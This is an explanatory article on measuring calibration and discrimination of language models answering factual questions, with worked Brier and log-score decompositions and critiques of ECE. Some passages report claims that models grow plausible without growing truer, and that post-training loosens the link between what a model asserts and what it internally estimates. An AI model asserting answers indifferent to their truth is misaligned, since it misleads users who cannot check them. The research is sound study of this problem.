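# Calibration and discrimination in factual question answering as language models scale

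## What would it mean for a language model only to sound more right?

A language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of human writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People now use these programs to answer factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra. "Thursday" and "Sydney" are both wrong, but anyone who reads English can rule out "Thursday" without knowing any geography, because the answer must be a place. The wording doesn't rule out "Sydney", which is an Australian city and better known than Canberra, so someone going by familiarity alone would choose it.

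Surface plausibility is how likely a statement looks from its wording, topic and familiarity, apart from whether it is true. As an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", "Thursday" has almost none and "Sydney" has a lot. A model that switches from "Thursday" to "Sydney" has become more plausible, but it is still wrong and its mistake would fool more people. It would have to answer "Canberra" to become more accurate. Some critics suspect that language models have mostly improved in plausibility rather than accuracy. A user who doesn't already know an answer would struggle to check it.

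Factual question answering means answering short questions, each with one checkable answer, without a search engine or other tools. These restrictions keep the problem simple, because a model with a search engine can copy the answer, and a long essay can be plausible and useful but partly false.

A "larger" language model may have more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more training text or more training compute (the amount of calculation that training takes), and developers often increase all three together. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google dialogue models with 2 billion to 137 billion parameters and a training set of 1.56 trillion words. Training the largest version took about 58 days on 1,024 specialised chips. The smallest and largest LaMDA models differ mostly in size, whereas a comparison between LaMDA and a chatbot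 from 2026 would also include the effects of four years of changes in data and training methods.

One of those methods is post-training, which trains a base model further to follow instructions or earn rewards. A base model has learned only to predict text, so given "The capital of Australia is", it continues the sentence. A post-trained model responds to a question as an assistant would. Post-training can change how an answer sounds without adding any facts, so the claim that it only makes models sound more right needs different evidence from the same claim about size.

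### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer being right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.7 should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact values. A model that gives 0.3 to all its right answers and 0.2 to all its wrong ones discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the answers at 0.3 are always right and the answers at 0.2 are always wrong.

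The opposite failure, good calibration without discrimination, is easier to miss. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates it with two imaginary models. The first puts 90% confidence on every answer and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The second gets 80% right, and puts 95% on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 88%, above its accuracy, so it is less well calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Its calibration is also easy to fix by relabelling 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%. Relabelling can't help the first model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because all its answers have the same confidence.

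### Telling answers apart and telling errors apart

"Separating true from false" hides two different abilities.

Answer discrimination means telling the true answer to a question from false ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures it for a single question as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the model scores the right answer higher. A share of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scoring would give about half. The wrong answers have to be of the right type. If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" should be compared with "London" and not with a string like "#%", because a model could score "Paris" above "#%" every time on surface plausibility alone.

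Gekhman and colleagues treat this ranking ability as what it means for a model to know a fact. They don't simply check the answer the model writes, because that answer can change with the phrasing of the question or the procedure for choosing each next word. Throughout, "know" refers only to this ranking ability and implies nothing about belief or understanding.

Error discrimination is a model's ability to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. The model answers each of many questions once, and it discriminates well if its confidence tends to be higher on the answers it got right. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model needs this ability to withhold its wrong answers while keeping its right ones.

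A model can have either ability without the other. Suppose a model picks the truth from four options nine times in ten, always with a confidence of 0.9. It is good at telling answers apart, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers are wrong. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of the reverse, with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are right and all ten get a score of 1. On the hard question, one response is right and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC for the twenty responses pooled together is 0.9, which looks excellent, but within either question it is 0.5 because all ten responses have the same score.

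The score reflects which question is hard. That is real information, but a model could get it from simple cues, such as whether a question concerns a famous city or an obscure record label. A good AUROC across questions therefore doesn't show that the model can recognise the true answer to any one of them. Testing that ability requires a separate measure that compares several responses to one question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes one close to Gekhman's. It takes pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence.

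### Where the confidence number comes from

Researchers get at a model's confidence in at least five ways:

- They read off the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, often averaging over length so that long answers don't lose out.
- They ask the model to state a number, such as "90% sure".
- They put the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count agreement: "Canberra" seven times in ten gives 0.7.
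- They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the word "True" as the confidence, a quantity that papers write as P(True).
- They train a small classifier, or probe, to predict whether the answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a response.

Papers often use one name for these five different measurements. The probability of the answer's words is the most suspect of them when the concern is plausibility. Cacioli, who uses it, calls it a fluency measure because it reflects how natural the answer is as text as well as how good it is. A stated number is also generated text, so the model may have learned to write "95%" without that number reflecting how likely the answer is to be right. A probe learns from labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so a high score may show that the information is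 present inside the model without showing that the model uses it.

Two papers from October 2026 compare several confidence signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement among samples and an internal signal. *Not One Belief* (2026) scores stated confidence, answer probability, a probe and P(True) against the same answers, and concludes that researchers have to say which signal they are calibrating. Any claim that models have or haven't become better at recognising their errors should also specify the signal.

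### Three claims that are easy to run together

With these terms in hand, the complaint that models only sound more right turns out to cover at least three different claims:

- **A.** Larger models sound better but are no truer.
- **B.** Larger models know more facts but recognise their own errors no better.
- **C.** Only the match between confidence and frequency improves.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the fullest recent case for A in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a language model learns how language behaves but nothing about what is true. They say more data and parameters refine the same calculation, so scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity". In their view, adding search tools makes the system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They call the result epistemia, in which linguistic plausibility replaces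 evaluation. Writing for general readers in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi said more bluntly that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place".

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond to a 2026 *Nature* essay which argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They write that models replace epistemic evaluation with "generative plausibility", and describe models rating news sources confidently in cases that made people hesitate. That is a fair worry about judgement, but a news source's reliability can't be checked against a single answer, as the name of a capital city can. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also co-founded an AI company, calls models "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting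 things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He says that optimising for anything other than truth, including user satisfaction, will erode truth. The philosopher Mike Hicks responded to a 2024 *Nature* study of larger models by describing a system "getting better at pretending to be knowledgeable", a remark Landymore repeats in *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds*.

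These critics are awkward to cite in support of A. Quattrociocchi and colleagues state that epistemia "does not depend on error rates" and persists even when answers are accurate and calibrated. On that reading, no test score could count against their view, because they object to how the answer was produced. They can also explain rising accuracy, because most text about Australia's capital names the right city, so a better predictor of text will produce more true sentences. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating model responses, is even less concerned with the model's accuracy alone, since it treats error as a joint product of plausible text and the shortcuts readers take.

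But the same critics also make claims that evidence could refute. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models lack metacognition entirely and can't track the reliability of their own representations. Taken at face value, that implies an AUROC near 0.5 at every size. The *Scientific American* article makes a qualified claim, that a model can't tell reliable claims from unreliable ones "except by analogy to prior linguistic patterns". A fair test therefore has to make the wrong answers at least as plausible as the right one, which is roughly what TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, sets out to do. Claim A is stated here in a form that such tests can refute, which is stronger than some of these critics would accept.

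Two related positions are milder. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that scale alone does less for factual grounding than for the quality of conversation, which leaves room for it to help with both. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, blame post-training instead of size. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", speech that is indifferent to truth. They argue that training on human ratings weakens the link between what a model asserts and the probability it assigns internally, without making its internal estimates less accurate. If they are right, a probe of those estimates and the model's stated confidence could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

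Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make Claim B in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that most gains on factual questions have come from encoding more facts, and few from better awareness of where the model's knowledge stops.

Claim C is harder to attribute to anyone. Yona and colleagues come close when they warn that good calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, but they also think models have learned more facts, which contradicts C. C is most useful as a skeptical reading of any paper that reports only better calibration, since a model could achieve that result merely by learning its own average success rate.

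The claims differ in what they predict as models grow:

| Claim | Accuracy | Calibration | Answer discrimination, against plausible wrong answers | Error discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sounds better, no truer | Flat | No better, and worse if confidence rises with fluency | Flat | Flat |
| B. More facts, no better at recognising errors | Rises | Could go either way | Rises | Flat |
| C. Only confidence matches frequency better | Flat | Improves | Flat | Flat |

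"Flat" in the accuracy column should allow for a small rise. A model that stops answering "Thursday" and starts guessing blindly among ten Australian cities will be right about one time in ten, even though it still can't tell Canberra from Sydney. Claim A is consistent with gains up to that guessing rate, but not with a model that repeatedly chooses correct answers over more familiar false ones, such as Canberra over Sydney.

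Accuracy figures alone could refute both A and C, but not B. Testing B requires a confidence for each answer and a record of which answers were right. Even with those data, a single score may not be enough, because the common scores for probabilities improve when either calibration or discrimination improves.

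## How does a probability score split into calibration and resolution?

A scoring rule turns a confidence and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the average of the penalty (p − y)² over all the answers, where p is the model's confidence in its answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. The penalty for a confidence of 0.9 is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

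Some scoring rules encourage exaggeration. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the penalty is the plain distance between p and y. Giving 0.7 costs 0.42 on average, but giving 1 costs only 0.3, so training a model to lower this penalty would push it towards claiming certainty. A scoring rule is proper if no confidence has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other confidence has a higher one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. If q is the true probability that the answer is right, the expected penalty is

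q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The choice of p has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, points out that small errors in p therefore add very little to the expected score. A confidence that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01, whatever the true probability.

### Murphy's identity

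Nobody knows the true probability that a single answer is correct, but the success rate over many answers is easy to measure. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy used such rates to split the Brier score into three parts. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses only school algebra.

Sort the answers into groups, so that group k holds every answer with confidence pₖ. Let wₖ be the group's share of all answers, qₖ the fraction of its answers that are right, and ȳ the model's overall accuracy. Within a group, the average penalty is the expression above with pₖ and qₖ in place of p and q. Averaging over the groups gives

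Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ).

Because the group success rates average out to ȳ, the sum on the right equals ȳ − Σ wₖqₖ². The variance of those success rates is Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² = Σ wₖqₖ² − ȳ². Substituting for Σ wₖqₖ² gives Murphy's identity:

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

or, in words, Brier = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, so it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. Many papers call it "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value is worse. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) suggests calling it "miscalibration" instead.

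Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall accuracy. The values of pₖ don't appear in it, because confidence affects resolution only by sorting answers into groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the same result from the law of total variance in a couple of lines.

Uncertainty is the Brier score a model would get by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. In weather forecasting, this term is the same for all forecasters because they predict the same events. When a model rates its own answers, ȳ is the model's own accuracy, so the term differs between models with different accuracies.

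Since y records whether the model's own answer was right, resolution in this form measures error discrimination, not answer discrimination.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.6 every time. Model B gives 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Model C sorts its answers into the same two groups as B, but gives 1.0 where B gives 0.9 and 0.6 where B gives 0.3.

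Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Model A has a single group whose success rate equals both its confidence and the overall accuracy, so its calibration term and resolution are both 0. Model B's confidences match its success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, so its calibration term is also 0. Both rates differ from the overall accuracy of 0.6 by 0.3, so Model B's resolution is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.09. Model C has the same resolution as B because it has the same groups. Its confidence is too high by 0.1 in one group and by 0.3 in the other, so its calibration term is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.05.

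| Model | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

Adding up the penalties directly gives the same totals. For Model C, the five wrong answers at 1.0 add 1 each, the 15 right answers at 0.6 add 0.16 each, and the 35 wrong answers at 0.6 add 0.36 each. The sum is 20, or 0.20 per question.

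Model C is the worst calibrated of the three but still scores better than Model A. Anyone who knows Model C's track record can easily correct it by reading 1.0 as 0.9 and 0.6 as 0.3, which gives the same forecasts as Model B. Relabelling cannot improve Model A. Claim C, that only the match between confidence and frequency improves with scale, would be right if larger models differed from smaller ones only as Model B differs from Model C, and wrong if the change were from Model A to Model B.

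Resolution and AUROC usually rank models' discrimination in the same order, but not always. A model that gave 0.1 to all its right answers and 0.9 to all its wrong ones would have the highest possible resolution, 0.24, because each group would contain only right or only wrong answers. Its AUROC would be 0. In the identity, the reversal affects only the calibration term, which would be 0.81.

### Why neither the Brier score nor ECE is enough

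Hoessly lists "a low Brier score indicates good calibration" among the common misconceptions in clinical research. Models A and C show why it is wrong. At 60% accuracy, a Brier score of 0.20 implies only that resolution exceeds the calibration term by 0.04. Model C is one example. A perfectly calibrated model could also score 0.20 by giving 0.8 to 50 answers and 0.4 to the other 50. A model that gave 0.55 to every right answer and 0.45 to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, but it would also score 0.20 to two decimal places.

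Expected calibration error (ECE) has the opposite problem, because it leaves out resolution. It is the average absolute gap between confidence and success rate, Σ wₖ|pₖ − qₖ|, so it is 0 for Models A and B and 0.2 for Model C. A developer who selected models by ECE would have no reason to prefer B to A, and would choose A over C.

ECE isn't a proper score either, since a model can lower it by giving something other than the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an extreme example. In it, the true probabilities vary continuously between 1/3 and 2/3, and one model gives each of them exactly. No two of its confidences are the same, so every answer forms its own group with a success rate of 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. A model that always gives 0.5 has one big group, and its ECE shrinks towards 0 as the number of questions grows.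 Even a model that always gives slightly more than 0.5, and so is miscalibrated, can have a lower ECE than the one that gives the true probabilities.

Rounding the confidences into broader groups makes the example less extreme, but the incentive remains. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for ECE and the other established calibration measures they consider, replacing all of a model's confidences with their average does not raise the error in any sample. If outcomes arrive one at a time, the forecaster doesn't even need to give the same forecast every time. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a strategy in which the forecaster chooses later forecasts to cancel out earlier errors and ends with an ECE of exactly 0.

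Hartline and colleagues construct a measure without this flaw. It splits the answers into two groups at a random confidence level, squares the total error in each group, and averages over all possible splits. Reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. It still measures only calibration, so distinguishing right answers from wrong ones does not in itself improve a model's score.

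### The logarithmic score and other proper scores

The logarithmic score charges −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. It is strictly proper, and it treats confident errors far more harshly than the Brier score does. Its expected value when the true probability is q is H(q) + KL(q‖p), where

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

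H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra penalty for giving p when the truth is q. They play the parts that q(1 − q) and (p − q)² play in the Brier score, and the split has the same shape:

Log score = Σ wₖKL(qₖ‖pₖ) − Σ wₖKL(qₖ‖ȳ) + H(ȳ).

*Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives this decomposition alongside the Brier version for a classifier's confidence in its top answer, much like a language model rating its own answers. In the example, uncertainty is 0.673. Model A scores 0.673, and Model B scores 0.468 because its resolution is 0.205.

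Model C's score is infinite because it gave a confidence of 1.0 to five wrong answers, and the penalty for a wrong answer at 1.0 is infinite. If it had given 0.99 instead, it would have scored 0.632 and beaten Model A. At 0.999 it would have scored 0.743 and lost to Model A. Its ability to sort right answers from wrong ones is the same in all these cases, so a comparison of total scores would depend on how close to 1.0 the model set its highest confidence.

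*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits in this way. Let s(p, q) be the expected penalty for giving p when the true probability is q. Then e(q) = s(q, q) is the expected penalty for giving the true probability, and d(p, q) = s(p, q) − e(q) is the extra penalty for giving p instead. The extra penalty is never negative because the score is proper.

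The average penalty in group k is d(pₖ, qₖ) + e(qₖ). To split e(qₖ) further, Bröcker compares it with the penalty for giving the overall accuracy ȳ to that group, which is s(ȳ, qₖ) = e(qₖ) + d(ȳ, qₖ). For a fixed forecast, the expected penalty is a straight-line function of the true probability, so s(ȳ, qₖ) averages out over the groups to s(ȳ, ȳ), which is e(ȳ). Therefore

Score = Σ wₖd(pₖ, qₖ) − Σ wₖd(ȳ, qₖ) + e(ȳ).

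DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar result for two outcomes in 1982. Bröcker's version allows any finite number of outcomes, so it also covers the probabilities a model assigns to the four options of a multiple-choice question.

Bröcker also works out when different proper scores must agree about resolution. Suppose one model's confidence, with random noise added if necessary, is enough to imitate another model's confidence, so that the imitation has the same statistical relation to the outcomes. The first model then has at least as much resolution as the second under every strictly proper score. Model B therefore has at least as much resolution as Model A, because we can imitate A by ignoring B's confidence and always writing 0.6. When neither model's confidence can be used to imitate the other's, Bröcker thinks it plausible that the ranking depends on the score. The guarantee covers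 only resolution, so miscalibration can still reverse the order of the total scores, as it does for Models A and C under the logarithmic score.

### Recalibration and ranking

Turning Model C into Model B is an example of recalibration, which replaces each confidence p with a new number g(p). If g is strictly increasing, it keeps the confidences in the same order and preserves ties. AUROC depends only on how the confidences of right answers compare with those of wrong ones, so it can't change. Resolution doesn't change either, because the answers stay in the same groups. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy, which recalibration doesn't affect, so only the calibration term of the score changes.

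Researchers can therefore separate the terms by fitting g on some of the questions, applying it to the rest, and measuring how far the score falls. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, restate the result that the best possible g replaces each confidence with the actual success rate at that confidence, which brings the calibration term to 0. They warn against fitting g on the data used to train the classifier, because this would make the calibration look better than it is.

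In practice, the accuracy of the split depends on the recalibration map. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve with few parameters. If the true relation between confidence and success has another shape, some miscalibration remains, and a researcher who attributes all the remaining error to a lack of discrimination will understate how well the model's confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A map with flat stretches causes a different problem because it gives the same score to answers that previously had different scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore state the AUROC result for non-decreasing maps only "up to tie-handling conventions".

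Temperature scaling can change AUROC on multiple-choice questions. It sharpens or softens the probabilities of all the options together, so the new confidence in the top option depends on how the rest of the probability was spread. AUROC is guaranteed to stay the same only under strictly increasing maps that act on the confidence number alone. Suppose the options have probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on one question, and 0.49, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17 on another. A temperature of one half squares these probabilities and rescales them to a total of 1. The top confidence stays at 0.5 on the first question but rises from 0.49 to 0.73 on the second, which reverses the order of the two questions.

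### What the confidence number leaves out

Model B still has a Brier score of 0.15 after perfect calibration. Some of that may come from information in the questions that its confidence doesn't reflect. Perhaps it gave a confidence of 0.9 to 50 questions, 25 about capital cities and 25 about obscure record labels, and got all of the first set right but only 20 of the second. Its success rate across the 50 is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated at 0.9. But a confidence of 1.0 for the cities and 0.8 for the record labels would have given it a lower Brier score.

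Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6, given to one subgroup of patients who all have cancer and another in which only 20% do. A calibration curve plots the success rate at each confidence level. It would show 60% at 0.6 because averaging the two subgroups cancels their errors.

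To define the loss, let S be the model's confidence, C the actual success rate among answers with that confidence, and Q the probability that an answer is right given everything in the question. Writing E for an average over questions, the Brier score splits as

Brier = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The formula splits the score into the calibration term, the grouping loss and an irreducible remainder. The last two add up to uncertainty minus resolution, which is everything in Murphy's identity except the calibration term. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one with a success rate of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. A constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss that recalibration can't reduce.

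Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that what counts as irreducible depends on the information available. Once a model has answered a factual question, for example by saying that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the answer is either right or wrong, with no chance involved. Anyone with an answer key could assign every answer a probability of 0 or 1, and all of uncertainty minus resolution would then be grouping loss. A figure for grouping loss therefore means little without a statement of which information the model could have used, such as the question's topic.

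Researchers can estimate a minimum for the grouping loss without knowing Q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take answers with the same confidence, divide them by features of the input and compare success rates. If answers with 0.7 confidence split into halves with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that level is at least 0.1² = 0.01, and a finer division might reveal more. They found grouping loss in existing image and text classifiers, notably on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the measurement to generative language models.

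Recalibrating separately for each topic can reduce the loss. It can also raise AUROC above that of the original confidence, because a confidence of 0.9 about a city and 0.9 about a record label no longer map to the same number. But the improvement comes from the topic labels and the record of past answers on each topic, so it isn't evidence that the model was better at recognising its errors.

### Estimating the terms from real answers

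The three example models use at most two confidence levels each, but a real model's answer probabilities can take thousands of values that rarely repeat. If each answer therefore gets its own group, every group has a success rate of 0 or 1. Resolution is then at its maximum for any model, and the calibration term equals the whole Brier score. The usual remedy is binning, which groups answers whose confidence falls within a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9.

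Wide bins hide miscalibration, because overconfidence in one part of a bin can cancel underconfidence in another. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can make the calibration error look far smaller than it is, but never larger. For an image classifier they had recalibrated, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. Binning also discards differences in success rates within a bin. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this inflates the grouping loss, so binning can make a model look better calibrated and less discriminating than it is.

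Narrow bins, by contrast, inflate both terms when the sample is small. Success rates in small bins vary by chance, and because the terms square the gaps, the noise adds up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers in ten bins at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 should have a calibration term of 0, but chance alone would produce about 0.017 on average. That is a third of the term for Model C, which is seriously overconfident. Similarly, dividing Model A's answers into ten bins at random would give an average resolution of about 0.02, although its confidence contains no information about which answers are right.

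Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, address this small-sample bias. For the calibration term, the correction that Kumar and colleagues study subtracts qₖ(1 − qₖ)/(nₖ − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where nₖ is the number of answers in the bin. They prove that the number of answers needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins after this correction, and in proportion to the number of bins without it. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width.

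A calibration curve can change a lot with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted calibration curves for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got very different curves with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose isotonic regression, which uses the data to set the groups. The method starts with one group for each confidence level, in increasing order. It merges any group that has a lower success rate than the group before it, and stops when success rates never fall as confidence rises. Each final group's success rate becomes the recalibrated confidence for its answers.

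The calibration term is then the original score minus the recalibrated score. The discrimination term is the score for always giving the overall accuracy, minus the recalibrated score. Neither term is ever negative, and the original score equals the calibration term minus the discrimination term plus the score for always giving the overall accuracy. This split works for any proper score. Its terms match Murphy's whenever there are only a few confidence levels and success rises with confidence, as for Models B and C, but not for the perverse model that gave 0.1 to its right answers. Isotonic regression would merge all of that model's answers into one group and put its discrimination at 0, which fits its AUROC better than Murphy's 0.24 does.

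In the Niamey forecasts, poor calibration outweighed good discrimination for the European weather centre's ensemble. The ensemble had more discrimination than a reference forecast built from past rainfall, 0.044 against 0.032, but its calibration term was also larger, 0.066 against 0.022. Its Brier score was therefore worse, 0.266 against 0.234. Forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day would also have scored better, at 0.244.

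Isotonic regression doesn't fully remove the small-sample problem. With few answers, it fits some rising steps to pure noise, and these count as discrimination. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration map on separate data, or repeatedly fitting it on one part of the data and scoring it on another. The terms can then be slightly negative, but fitting noise no longer inflates the measured discrimination.

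## How can models of different accuracy be compared fairly?

Language models that rate their own answers may be predicting different outcomes. If one model answers "Sydney" and another answers "Canberra", each predicts whether its own answer is right. The uncertainty term in Murphy's identity therefore depends on the model's accuracy a. It equals a(1 − a), which is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time.

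If a model with accuracy a gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, all its answers fall into one group, so its resolution is 0. Its calibration term is (0.9 − a)², and its Brier score is (0.9 − a)² + a(1 − a), which simplifies to 0.81 − 0.8a.

| Accuracy | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
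| 92% | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The Brier score falls by 86% from the first row to the last, although the confidence is always 0.9 and so can't help anyone find an error. The score falls because accuracy rises to about the level of the confidence. The better calibration is real, because a confidence of 0.9 misleads users less at 92% accuracy than at 34%, but it isn't evidence that the model has become better at judging its answers.

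Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that the Brier score improves with accuracy in this way at any fixed confidence above 0.5. They found a similar pattern in 40 comparisons between pairs of real models. The gaps in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's.

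### Matching accuracy after the fact

Yang and colleagues try to remove the effect of differing accuracy by comparing models at equal accuracy. One of their methods keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another keeps all the answers but changes their weights. To treat a model with 90% accuracy as if it had 60%, it gives each right answer a weight of 0.6/0.9 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.1. These adjustments changed which model scored better in up to 53% of the comparisons between small and large models, depending on the method, score and confidence signal.

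Such a reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong, because both methods select or weight answers by their outcomes. Suppose a large model is right on 90 of 100 questions and always gives a confidence of 0.9, while a small model is right on 60 of those 90 and no others, and always gives 0.6. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the large model to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.3, against 0 for the small one. Keeping only the 70 questions with matching outcomes raises the success rate to 86%, so the large model's ECE is 0.04 and the small model's is 0.26. Each method makes a different model look worse calibrated. These comparisons can still show that a model is too confident in its mistakes, but they don't measure how well its confidence matches its actual success rate.

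### Fixing the outcomes in advance

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem if every model assigns probabilities to the same options. The outcome being predicted is then which option is right, which doesn't depend on the model's choice. The Brier score for a question is the sum of (pⱼ − yⱼ)² over its options, where pⱼ is the probability the model assigns to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0 to 2.

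To split the average score, let group k hold all the questions that received the same list of probabilities, pₖ₁, pₖ₂ and so on. Let qₖⱼ be the fraction of those questions on which option j is right, and ȳⱼ the same fraction for the whole test. The general formula that Bröcker derived becomes

Score = Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ(pₖⱼ − qₖⱼ)² − Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ(qₖⱼ − ȳⱼ)² + Σⱼ ȳⱼ(1 − ȳⱼ).

The last term depends only on the answer key. If each of four options is correct a quarter of the time, the term is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 for every model.

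Resolution now measures how well the probabilities narrow down the right option, which is answer discrimination. Suppose the model that always gives 0.9 divides the other 0.1 equally among the three remaining options, and that when it is wrong, each of those three is equally likely to be right. Its calibration term is then 4/3 × (0.9 − a)² and its resolution is 4/3 × (a − 0.25)². As its accuracy a rises from 34% to 92%, resolution rises from 0.01 to 0.60, whereas it stayed at 0 when the same model rated its own answers. The results differ because the model has become much better at choosing answers but no better at recognising its mistakes.

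A model can also gain resolution here by varying its confidence more usefully between questions, so the multi-option score alone can't test Claim B (more facts, but no better recognition of errors). The score is also hard to split accurately because, even with probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, four options allow 286 different lists, and most groups would be nearly empty. Researchers therefore often check calibration one option at a time, which is a weaker test.

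*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives an example from seven image classifiers that sort pictures into ten categories. Recalibrating each category separately by binning cut the category-by-category calibration term to a seventh of its original size, but it also cut accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0% and more than doubled the Brier score. When Resin split the score one category at a time, all of the damage appeared as lost discrimination. About half of it appeared as miscalibration when Resin also rescaled the estimated success rates to add up to 1 for each picture.

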